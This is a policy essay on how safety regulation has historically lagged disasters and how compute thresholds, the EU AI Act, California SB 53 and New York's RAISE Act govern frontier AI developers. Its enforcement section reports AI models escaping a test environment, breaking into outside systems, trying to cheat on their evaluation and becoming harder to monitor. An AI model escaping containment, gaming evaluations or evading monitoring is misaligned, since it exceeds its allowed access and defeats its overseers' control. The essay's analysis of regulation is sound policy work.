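Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, but his bill had stalled until newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Three months later, President Kennedy signed amendments that closed the loophole. Companies now had to wait for FDA approval and prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The number of new drugs fell by more than half after 1962, and the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the amendments. His critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and had also occurred in other countries.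 There is no reliable count of deaths from unsafe medicines before 1938, so nobody can make a table like the one for steamboats.

### Cars

A car first killed a pedestrian in the United States in 1899. For the next 67 years Congress set no general safety standards for cars, and manufacturers competed on styling and horsepower. Ford advertised seat belts and padded dashboards in 1956 but lost ground to Chevrolet that year, which convinced much of the industry that safety features did not sell cars.

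Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in November 1965. General Motors hired detectives to look into Nader's private life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that summer with no votes against it. Most of the first standards, which covered features such as steering columns that collapse in a crash, took effect in January 1968.

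According to National Safety Council figures reproduced by Langlois and colleagues, cars killed 18.2 people per 100 million vehicle-miles in the mid-1920s and 5.5 in 1967. Federal standards contributed hardly anything to that decline, but progress had nearly stopped by 1967. The rate fell by 8 per cent in the decade to 1967, 39 per cent in the next decade and 21 per cent in the one after that. The timing suggests that the act helped, although motorways, better emergency medicine and the lower speed limit of 1974 also saved lives. Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had achieved nothing, because drivers who felt safer drove less carefully and hit more pedestrians. Later studies generally found that this effect was smaller and that the standards saved lives overall.

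Rules did not always come quickly even when a regulator existed. Officials first proposed requiring airbags in 1969, but after lawsuits and changes of government, the requirement did not cover every new car until the 1998 model year.

### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

Aviation companies asked for regulation because frightened people do not buy tickets, and they supported the first federal safety law in 1926. The system it produced could not keep up with the growth in traffic. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed all 128 people aboard. Both were outside controlled airspace, where pilots had to look out for each other. Two more collisions, between airliners and military jets, killed about 60 people in the spring of 1958. That August Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and put it in charge of both civil and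 military traffic.

Flying became much safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Jet engines, radar and decades of accident investigation helped, as did certification, in which a regulator must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a design, so it has long let some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. In 2005 it began letting companies select and manage these delegates themselves. Boeing joined the program in 2009.

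In December 2010 Boeing's only large rival, Airbus, announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. By the following summer, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was preparing to order it in large numbers. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft but decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because that was quicker. The engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command.

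MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. During testing, Boeing roughly quadrupled how far the software could move the tail, and some of the FAA officials who decided on pilot training never learned of the change. Boeing had a financial reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a million dollars off each plane if pilots needed simulator training. The FAA had left much of the approval of MCAS to Boeing's delegates. A House committee later reported that 39 per cent of the delegates who answered a 2016 Boeing survey had perceived potential undue pressure.

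The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading led the plane's flight-control software, MCAS, to force a Lion Air flight into the sea. The FAA then estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the model three days later, after most other regulators had done so.

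The FAA had delegated certification work to manufacturers' employees for decades with tolerable results, so delegation alone did not cause the 737 MAX crashes. It failed when Boeing, which employed the delegates, was racing Airbus and had changed the design without making the danger clear to the FAA. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve individual delegates and made it illegal to interfere with their work. Proposals to copy aviation certification for AI face the same difficulty, because many of the people best able to test a frontier model work for its developer.

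### Two quick controls

In July 1974 eleven biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique that joins genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease, though nobody had been harmed. Researchers largely observed the pause, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to work out precautions, and resumed under rules that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in June 1976, which set a level of containment for each type of experiment.

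The process took 23 months because it did not need a statute. The NIH paid for most of the research and could attach conditions to its grants. In 1977 and 1978, Congress debated several bills to cover private companies but passed none. Hardly any industry existed to resist, since Genentech, the first major biotechnology company, was founded only in 1976. Laboratories were racing to publish, and a scientist who broke the pause could not publish the results without revealing the violation. When the feared diseases did not appear, the NIH began to relax the rules.

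The international response to ozone depletion is harder to call fast, because it came two years after scientists reported the ozone hole but 13 years after chemists predicted the damage. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers fought further limits. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production, and later replaced the cut with a ban.

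A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers already expected stricter rules at home and preferred limits that also bound their European competitors. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a government could gain little by letting its factories keep making CFCs.

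Supporters of both controls had to persuade only a small number of people, and scientists broadly agreed that precautions were necessary. Neither control required an industry to give up its main source of growth. Biologists could carry on in safer laboratories, and chemical companies could sell a different gas. Frontier AI also has few producers, but its researchers disagree about how serious the dangers are, and developers can't simply switch to a substitute.

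### How the choice of cases misleads

Choosing industries like the five above guarantees the conclusion that regulation comes late, because it means starting from disasters and then checking whether a law came first. When a rule works in time, no disaster follows and historians have little to write about. Almost nobody would know of Kelsey, for example, if she had stopped thalidomide and no other country had sold it.

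Bartrip (1980), in *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, cites the complaint that historians concentrate on reform "successes" and neglect the failures. Boiler explosions killed many people in Britain in the middle of the century and led to inquiries and repeated calls for action. Yet Parliament passed no general boiler law until 1882, and that law provided only for an investigation after each explosion. A list of disasters that produced laws leaves out cases like this, so it overstates how effective disasters are at producing laws.

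Some laws came too early. From 1865 Britain required a person to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and limited such vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament wrote the law for steam traction engines, but it also held back the first motor cars until 1896.

A law's measured benefit can also be misleading. Legislators tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better even without the law. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopaedia entry, counts seven explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before that act, though the series that Langlois and colleagues use implies only about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. Their method accounts for an unusually bad year better than the inspectors' totals do, because it compares the later years with a long trend.

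A fairer test would start with all the technologies that experts considered dangerous in, say, 1970, and find out which ones harmed people and when governments acted. Without such a study, the five industries can show how regulation comes to be late, but not how often this happens.

### Rules that wait for a disaster

The length of the delay depends heavily on the event it is measured from. The American response to the Grand Canyon collision came two years after that accident, but 36 years after airliners first collided in mid-air, over France in 1922.

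| Hazard | First harm or warning | Event that moved governments | Rule in effect | Years from first harm or warning | Years from event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1816 | Explosions of 1851–52 | 1852 | 36 | Under 1 |
| Railway coupling and braking | 1871 (call for an inquiry) | Accident statistics, 1889–90 | 1900 | 29 | About 10 |
| Untested medicines | 1933 (bill to replace the 1906 act) | Elixir deaths, 1937 | 1938 | 5 | Under 1 |
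| Unsafe car design | 1899 | Nader's book, 1965 | 1968 | 69 | 2 |
| Mid-air collisions | 1922 | Grand Canyon, 1956 | 1958 | 36 | 2 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974 (scientists' letter) | The same letter | 1976 | 2 | 2 |
| CFCs | 1974 (prediction) | Ozone hole, 1985 | 1989 | 15 | 4 |

Railways are the exception, mainly because Congress and the regulator allowed a long time for refitting. In most of the other industries, governments acted within about two years of a shock, after ignoring a steady toll for much longer. Langlois and colleagues cite an estimate by the historian Louis Hunter that steamboat explosions killed some 3,270 Americans between 1816 and 1848. Hunter thought single disasters close to home influenced legislators more than the total death toll did.

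A shock also leads to a law faster when someone has already drafted one. The Senate committee's boiler requirements were 12 years old in 1852, and both drug bills were before Congress when the scandals broke. The act of 1838 was supported by the Franklin Institute's research but lacked a workable system of inspection, and Congress took another 14 years to fix that. It may therefore be useful for officials to prepare a law even when it has no chance of passing at the time.

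Governments can learn from disasters only if the first one is small enough to survive and clear enough to explain. Boiler explosions before the 1852 act met both conditions, since none killed more than a few hundred people and engineers could examine the wreckage. One explosion also didn't make the next boiler more likely to burst. A government that waits for a disaster before it regulates will suffer at least one, however unlikely it was in any given year. The elixir killed about a hundred people before the law changed, but an engineered epidemic could kill millions.

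Stopping the cause may not end the harm, either. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to last until about 2066, roughly 80 years after governments agreed to limit the gases. Regulators can recall a medicine or ground an aircraft, but they cannot recall a pathogen that is already spreading or every copy of an AI model that has escaped its developer's control. To protect against those harms, they have to base rules on predictions, tests or near misses. Of the seven cases, only recombinant DNA came under control before anything had gone wrong.

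## Deciding which models a rule covers

A rule that applies before any harm occurs has to single out the dangerous models. Legislators can select models by the computation used to train them, by what they can do, or by the size of their developers, or they can let an official name particular models. The regulator will waste its few experts' time on harmless models if the test is too broad, and will miss the models the legislators were worried about if it is too narrow.

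### Counting operations

Training compute is the most common test, mainly because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict the next token, it uses each of its parameters, or weights, in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, and a model with *P* parameters and *D* training tokens needs

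*C* ≈ 6*PD*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this estimate for large language models that use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models *P* should include only the parameters in use.

For example, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

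6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This falls between two legal thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26. A model of the same size would cross the lower threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and the higher one after about 42 trillion. Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time and the speed each chip achieves. At the speed the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, training the example model would take about 12 weeks on 10,000 chips.

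Deciding which operations count is harder. The Commission includes those used to generate private training data, so if a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the operations for all 100 count. It excludes safety tests and failed experiments. It also allows an error of 30 per cent, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25.

### The thresholds in law

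The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models at two levels. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text, though there are exceptions, such as a large model that can only transcribe speech. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still has this figure. Because developers plan their computing in advance, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not begun.

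The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act originally covered only models that passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version follows California's definition of a covered model. An amendment also replaced New York's test for large developers, which was based on computing spending, with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

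In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law with a lower compute threshold that would apply only to large companies. Quartz reports that it would cover models above 10^25 FLOP if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

| Rule | Test for the model | Test for the company | Covers the example model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | None | Yes |
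| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heaviest duties | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heaviest duties | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | Above 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion | Yes, if the developer is large enough |

A company test lets legislators set a low compute threshold without burdening universities and start-ups. But if a law covers only models that meet both conditions, developers can stay outside it by failing either one. Under Anthropic's proposal, even the richest developer could release a dangerous model without taking on the new duties if training took only 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

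### Judging ability, and naming models

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet the underlying legal test, which is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer can try to prove that its model falls short, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The developer cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

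This test compares models with one another, and the Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve. A new model in 2028 could therefore fall outside the definition even if it is as dangerous as one the Act covers today. A law could avoid this by using a fixed standard, such as whether a model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen.

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who argued for regulating companies instead of models in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, doubt that a capability standard would work as the trigger for a law. Dangerous abilities tend to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts disagree about which test results should cause alarm. A developer could also avoid regulation by not looking for dangerous abilities, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider especially harmful because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows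 about the risks. A capability test is a safer trigger for extra precautions when the law already covers the developer and requires it to run the test.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The European Commission lists capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools among the criteria. Designation is the EU's main way to cover small but dangerous models. However, officials must first find out about the model, and the duties begin only when they inform the developer of their decision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists further development of the criteria among the work that the Commission has put off.

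### How dangerous models escape a compute test

Training compute is a poor guide to the abilities of a model that improves when given longer to work on a problem. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed shortly after the release. They also point out that hundreds of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, even though none of them would reach the threshold.

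If the threshold also counted the computation that a model performs in use, a popular model would cross it simply by having many customers. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it processes, so it would pass 10^25 operations after 50 trillion tokens.

Distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one, is another way to gain ability with less computation. Suppose a developer uses the 400-billion-parameter model from the example to help train a model a tenth of its size. Training the small model on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the large model generated one trillion of those tokens, the Commission would add 8 × 10^23 FLOP for generating them. The total of 4.4 × 10^24 is less than half the EU threshold, because the Commission does not count the computation used to train the large model.

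JD Supra reports that New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, covered distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million, whereas California's law does not mention them explicitly. New York dropped that provision when it adopted California's definition.

Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute threshold even if nobody tries to evade it. If they halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after about three years and four months, so the threshold could miss models with that ability. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more developers cross the threshold with unremarkable models, so the rule can also cover too many models.

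Other companies can also change a model after its release. The European Commission normally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the example model. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* defends the high threshold as a way to spare the many firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes from a provider's obligations. That is reasonable for a hospital's software supplier, but it leaves a gap when a developer has published the weights and cannot supervise the people who download them.

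A model may meet the compute test but never leave the company that built it. The EU's duties apply to providers that place a model on the market. The Commission says internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps researchers build its successor might meet neither condition. California's law handles this case better because it covers any developer that has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. New York's law applies only to developers that make their models available in the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

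### When a proxy stops working

Legislators use training compute, which is easy to measure, as a proxy for danger. A proxy can be useful without being exact. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but the police can enforce it far more easily than an order to drive safely. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. A rule is misspecified when the mismatch between the proxy and its target is bad enough to defeat the rule's purpose.

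American export controls on supercomputers show how a rule based on computing power can become outdated. In 1991 the government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Foreign companies were soon selling computers that fast, so officials raised the limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85 billion operations a second. By then, buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. No limit on a single machine could prevent this, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

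Raising the limit kept ordinary computers below it, but could not solve the problem of clusters. AI rules face both problems. A regulator can raise a compute threshold when too many harmless models cross it, but a threshold low enough to cover a team of small models or a distilled model would also cover many others.

Some proxies fail because legislators wrongly predict which product will succeed. In 1992 Congress required makers of digital music recorders to pay royalties, expecting digital tape to become the standard. The law excluded music stored on computer hard drives, so it did not cover the first MP3 players and was obsolete within six years. By contrast, Nevada's 2011 law defined driverless cars too broadly. It covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the state had to replace it.

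In Europe, the main complaint is that the 10^25 threshold has become too low. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and the Commission had still not promised a change. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

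Whether the EU should raise the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If the purpose is to watch for new abilities at the frontier, covering tens of weaker models is a distraction. But if a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can help someone make a weapon, it does not become safer when stronger models appear. As algorithms improve, 10^25 FLOP also produces a more capable model each year, which is another reason not to raise the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that legislators state a rule's purpose in its text and require regular reviews, which would at least force the EU to decide openly what the threshold is for.

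### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose making the developer the main target of the law. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with finance, where regulators supervise the bank as a whole because products change quickly and a bank's failure can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. Medicines change little once made, so regulators can approve each one separately.

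This approach has several advantages. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than changes in training methods, and the list of leading developers changes more slowly than the list of leading models. The law can cover dangers that are not tied to any one model, such as a spy among the staff or the theft of a secret algorithm. It can also cover internal use without requiring regulators to decide first whether a model is on the market. Regulators also do not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company can report at regular intervals on everything it is training or using.

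A company might try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. However, their sample text defines the relevant research partly by whether it aims at reasoning abilities comparable to those of typical human cognition. That phrase could cause as much dispute among lawyers as counting FLOP does among engineers.

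The heaviest duties in California and New York apply only to companies above a revenue threshold, so a laboratory that lives on investors' money could train a frontier model and escape them while earning almost nothing. Anthropic's proposal would also cover companies that spend more than $1 billion on research, whatever they earn.

Company-based regulation works least well when models with dangerous abilities become cheap to build. If a small firm can build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a law that covers only companies spending $1 billion will not apply to that firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this, but argue that the largest developers would still need special rules because new kinds of danger are likely to appear at those companies first.

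Legislators could also regulate all of a company's risky activities once it has trained one model above a threshold. For example, any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to assess its smaller, distilled and internal models too. The developer could then no longer avoid a duty by keeping a particular model below the threshold. Small developers would remain outside the law, so the regulator would still need the power to designate their models and enough information to know when to use it.

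## What laws in force require of model developers

The EU AI Act covers the 400-billion-parameter example model from the previous section if its developer offers it in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The developer has the same duties as any provider of a general-purpose model, and extra ones because the model is above the systemic-risk threshold.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

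The developer must keep technical documentation on the model and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information about the model's abilities and limits to meet their own duties. A firm that adapts the model for hospitals can therefore ask the developer what it knows about the model's weaknesses.

The developer also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act, says that programs collecting training data from the web should copy only material they can lawfully access and should obey machine-readable notices from publishers who have reserved their rights.

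Finally, the developer must publish a summary of its training data. According to Steptoe, a law firm, the official template covers the main datasets, the most important websites the developer collected text from, and how it processed the data. A newspaper may learn from the summary that its website was a major source, but not which articles the developer used.

A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free licence and earns nothing from the model can be exempt from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

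Compliance was patchy while nobody could enforce the rules. An official complained that larger providers were reluctant to share information, including through the compulsory data summary (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, March 2026). Some smaller providers had been more open.

### Extra duties for systemic risk

Besides notifying the Commission, the developer of the example model must test it for dangerous abilities, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack. The developer must also report any serious incident to the AI Office without undue delay.

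Unlike the maker of a new drug, the developer does not need permission to release its product.

The Act describes these duties briefly, and the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice gives the details. A developer that follows the chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will measure risk, how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. It sends the framework to the AI Office. The framework must cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

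Before releasing the model, the developer applies the framework to it and sets out the results in a model report, which it also sends to the AI Office. The report must justify the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable, much as a safety case does. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

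The Code sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. The developer has 2 days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The chapter lets developers choose how much risk to accept, although the AI Office can challenge their choice. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

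### Signing the Code, or not

In 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed.

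A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties, but it must show that it meets them in some other way. The Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the differences. The company can also expect more questions, because officials will know less about its methods. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but does not prove it, so the AI Office can still pursue a signatory that ignores its own framework.

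### The AI Office's powers, from a letter to a recall

The AI Office alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes. It prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a developer's methods and suggest improvements. It held these talks for a year before it could punish a company, and says they will continue.

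If talks are not enough, the Commission's mildest formal step is to request information. According to the law firm Orrick (2024), the Commission can ask for all the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It can fine a company solely for ignoring the request or giving false answers.

The next step is to test the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets officials demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. Their access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging of what they do. Without that rule, a developer could watch the tests and prepare its next model to pass them.

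Outside experts can run these tests for the Commission. To judge whether an expert is independent, officials must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. This rule sensibly guards against conflicts of interest, but few organisations can test frontier models, and many of them work with developers.

If the AI Office finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it, for example by strengthening safeguards against misuse. In the most serious cases, it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

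The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it finishes an investigation. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence suggests that the developer has broken the Act. This is the closest the EU comes to a power to block a release. However, officials would need to know about the danger in time, and they may receive the safety report only shortly before the model's release.

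Fines take longer to impose. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The company can also see the evidence against it, with some limits to protect trade secrets. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, though court cases can extend that limit.

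### How much a fine would hurt

The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model with worldwide annual turnover *T* is

max(€15 million, 0.03*T*).

The two amounts are equal when turnover is €500 million. A company with a turnover of €200 million could pay €15 million, or 7.5 per cent of its sales. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay €1.5 billion, or about 11 days' sales.

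Turnover here means turnover in the previous financial year, which helps companies that are growing quickly. If the larger company's sales had doubled since then, the same fine would equal five and a half days of its current sales.

The fine may not deter a company that expects to gain a great deal by releasing a model early. If the company thinks it has an even chance of paying the full €1.5 billion, the expected cost is €750 million, and it would still profit from skipping a precaution that would cause a more expensive delay. Losing access to the European market could be a much stronger deterrent. If a fifth of the company's sales were in the EU, a year's exclusion would cost €10 billion in revenue, nearly seven times the maximum fine.

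### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

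Many of the questions concerned copyright. A smaller group of leading developers also had to explain how they protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The AI Office asked them what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor models after release.

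Two incidents that summer made the questions urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and were trying to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

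Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but officials judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A second set of questions in November covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies had answered by 24 November.

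The Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Bloomberg report relies on unnamed sources, and the Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. As of early December, it had not found that either company broke the Act, and it had not fined anyone.

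The main legal difficulty is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, who thinks the Act clearly does not apply to testing. It also quotes an unnamed Commission official, who replies that the Act can apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, and notes that Hugging Face has European customers.

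The official's argument would make the duty depend partly on where the damage occurs. A developer could run the same careless test twice and come under the Act only when the model reached a company that serves Europeans. The Commission could avoid this result by arguing that the developer had failed to assess the risks of a model it was already selling or preparing to sell, but it would then have to prove that the test was connected to that model.

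In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded developers that officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports. The AI Office has few people to use that power. Stan put the relevant unit at 36 people when enforcement began, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times figure of about 40 in the AI safety unit. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

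A small office can send letters to 30 companies but cannot test all their models in depth, so it will probably have to concentrate on a few developers and rely on outside experts for much of the technical work.

### California and New York

American states rely more on public disclosure. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect in January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply only to large developers of frontier models. The table compares these laws with the EU rules, including the Code of Practice.

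| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office | Published | Published |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Confidential channel to the AI Office | Protection from retaliation and an anonymous channel inside the company | No special protection in the act |
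| Outside checks | Independent evaluators in most cases | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit |
| Maximum penalty | Higher of €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect their models' weights. This makes the framework legally binding, which is an advance on the voluntary pledges made at Seoul. But each company writes its own framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

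When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could break the law by claiming to have run a test it skipped, even if the model never hurt anybody.

Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries, and the office cannot order a developer to stop using a model.

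California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone might meet neither description, so the break-in at Hugging Face would not necessarily have required a report.

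SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or inside the company. This may be one of its most useful provisions, because staff who have seen a failed test can tell officials about problems they have never heard of. The protection is less useful to a software engineer who discovers a danger by accident, because it mainly covers employees responsible for managing the risks.

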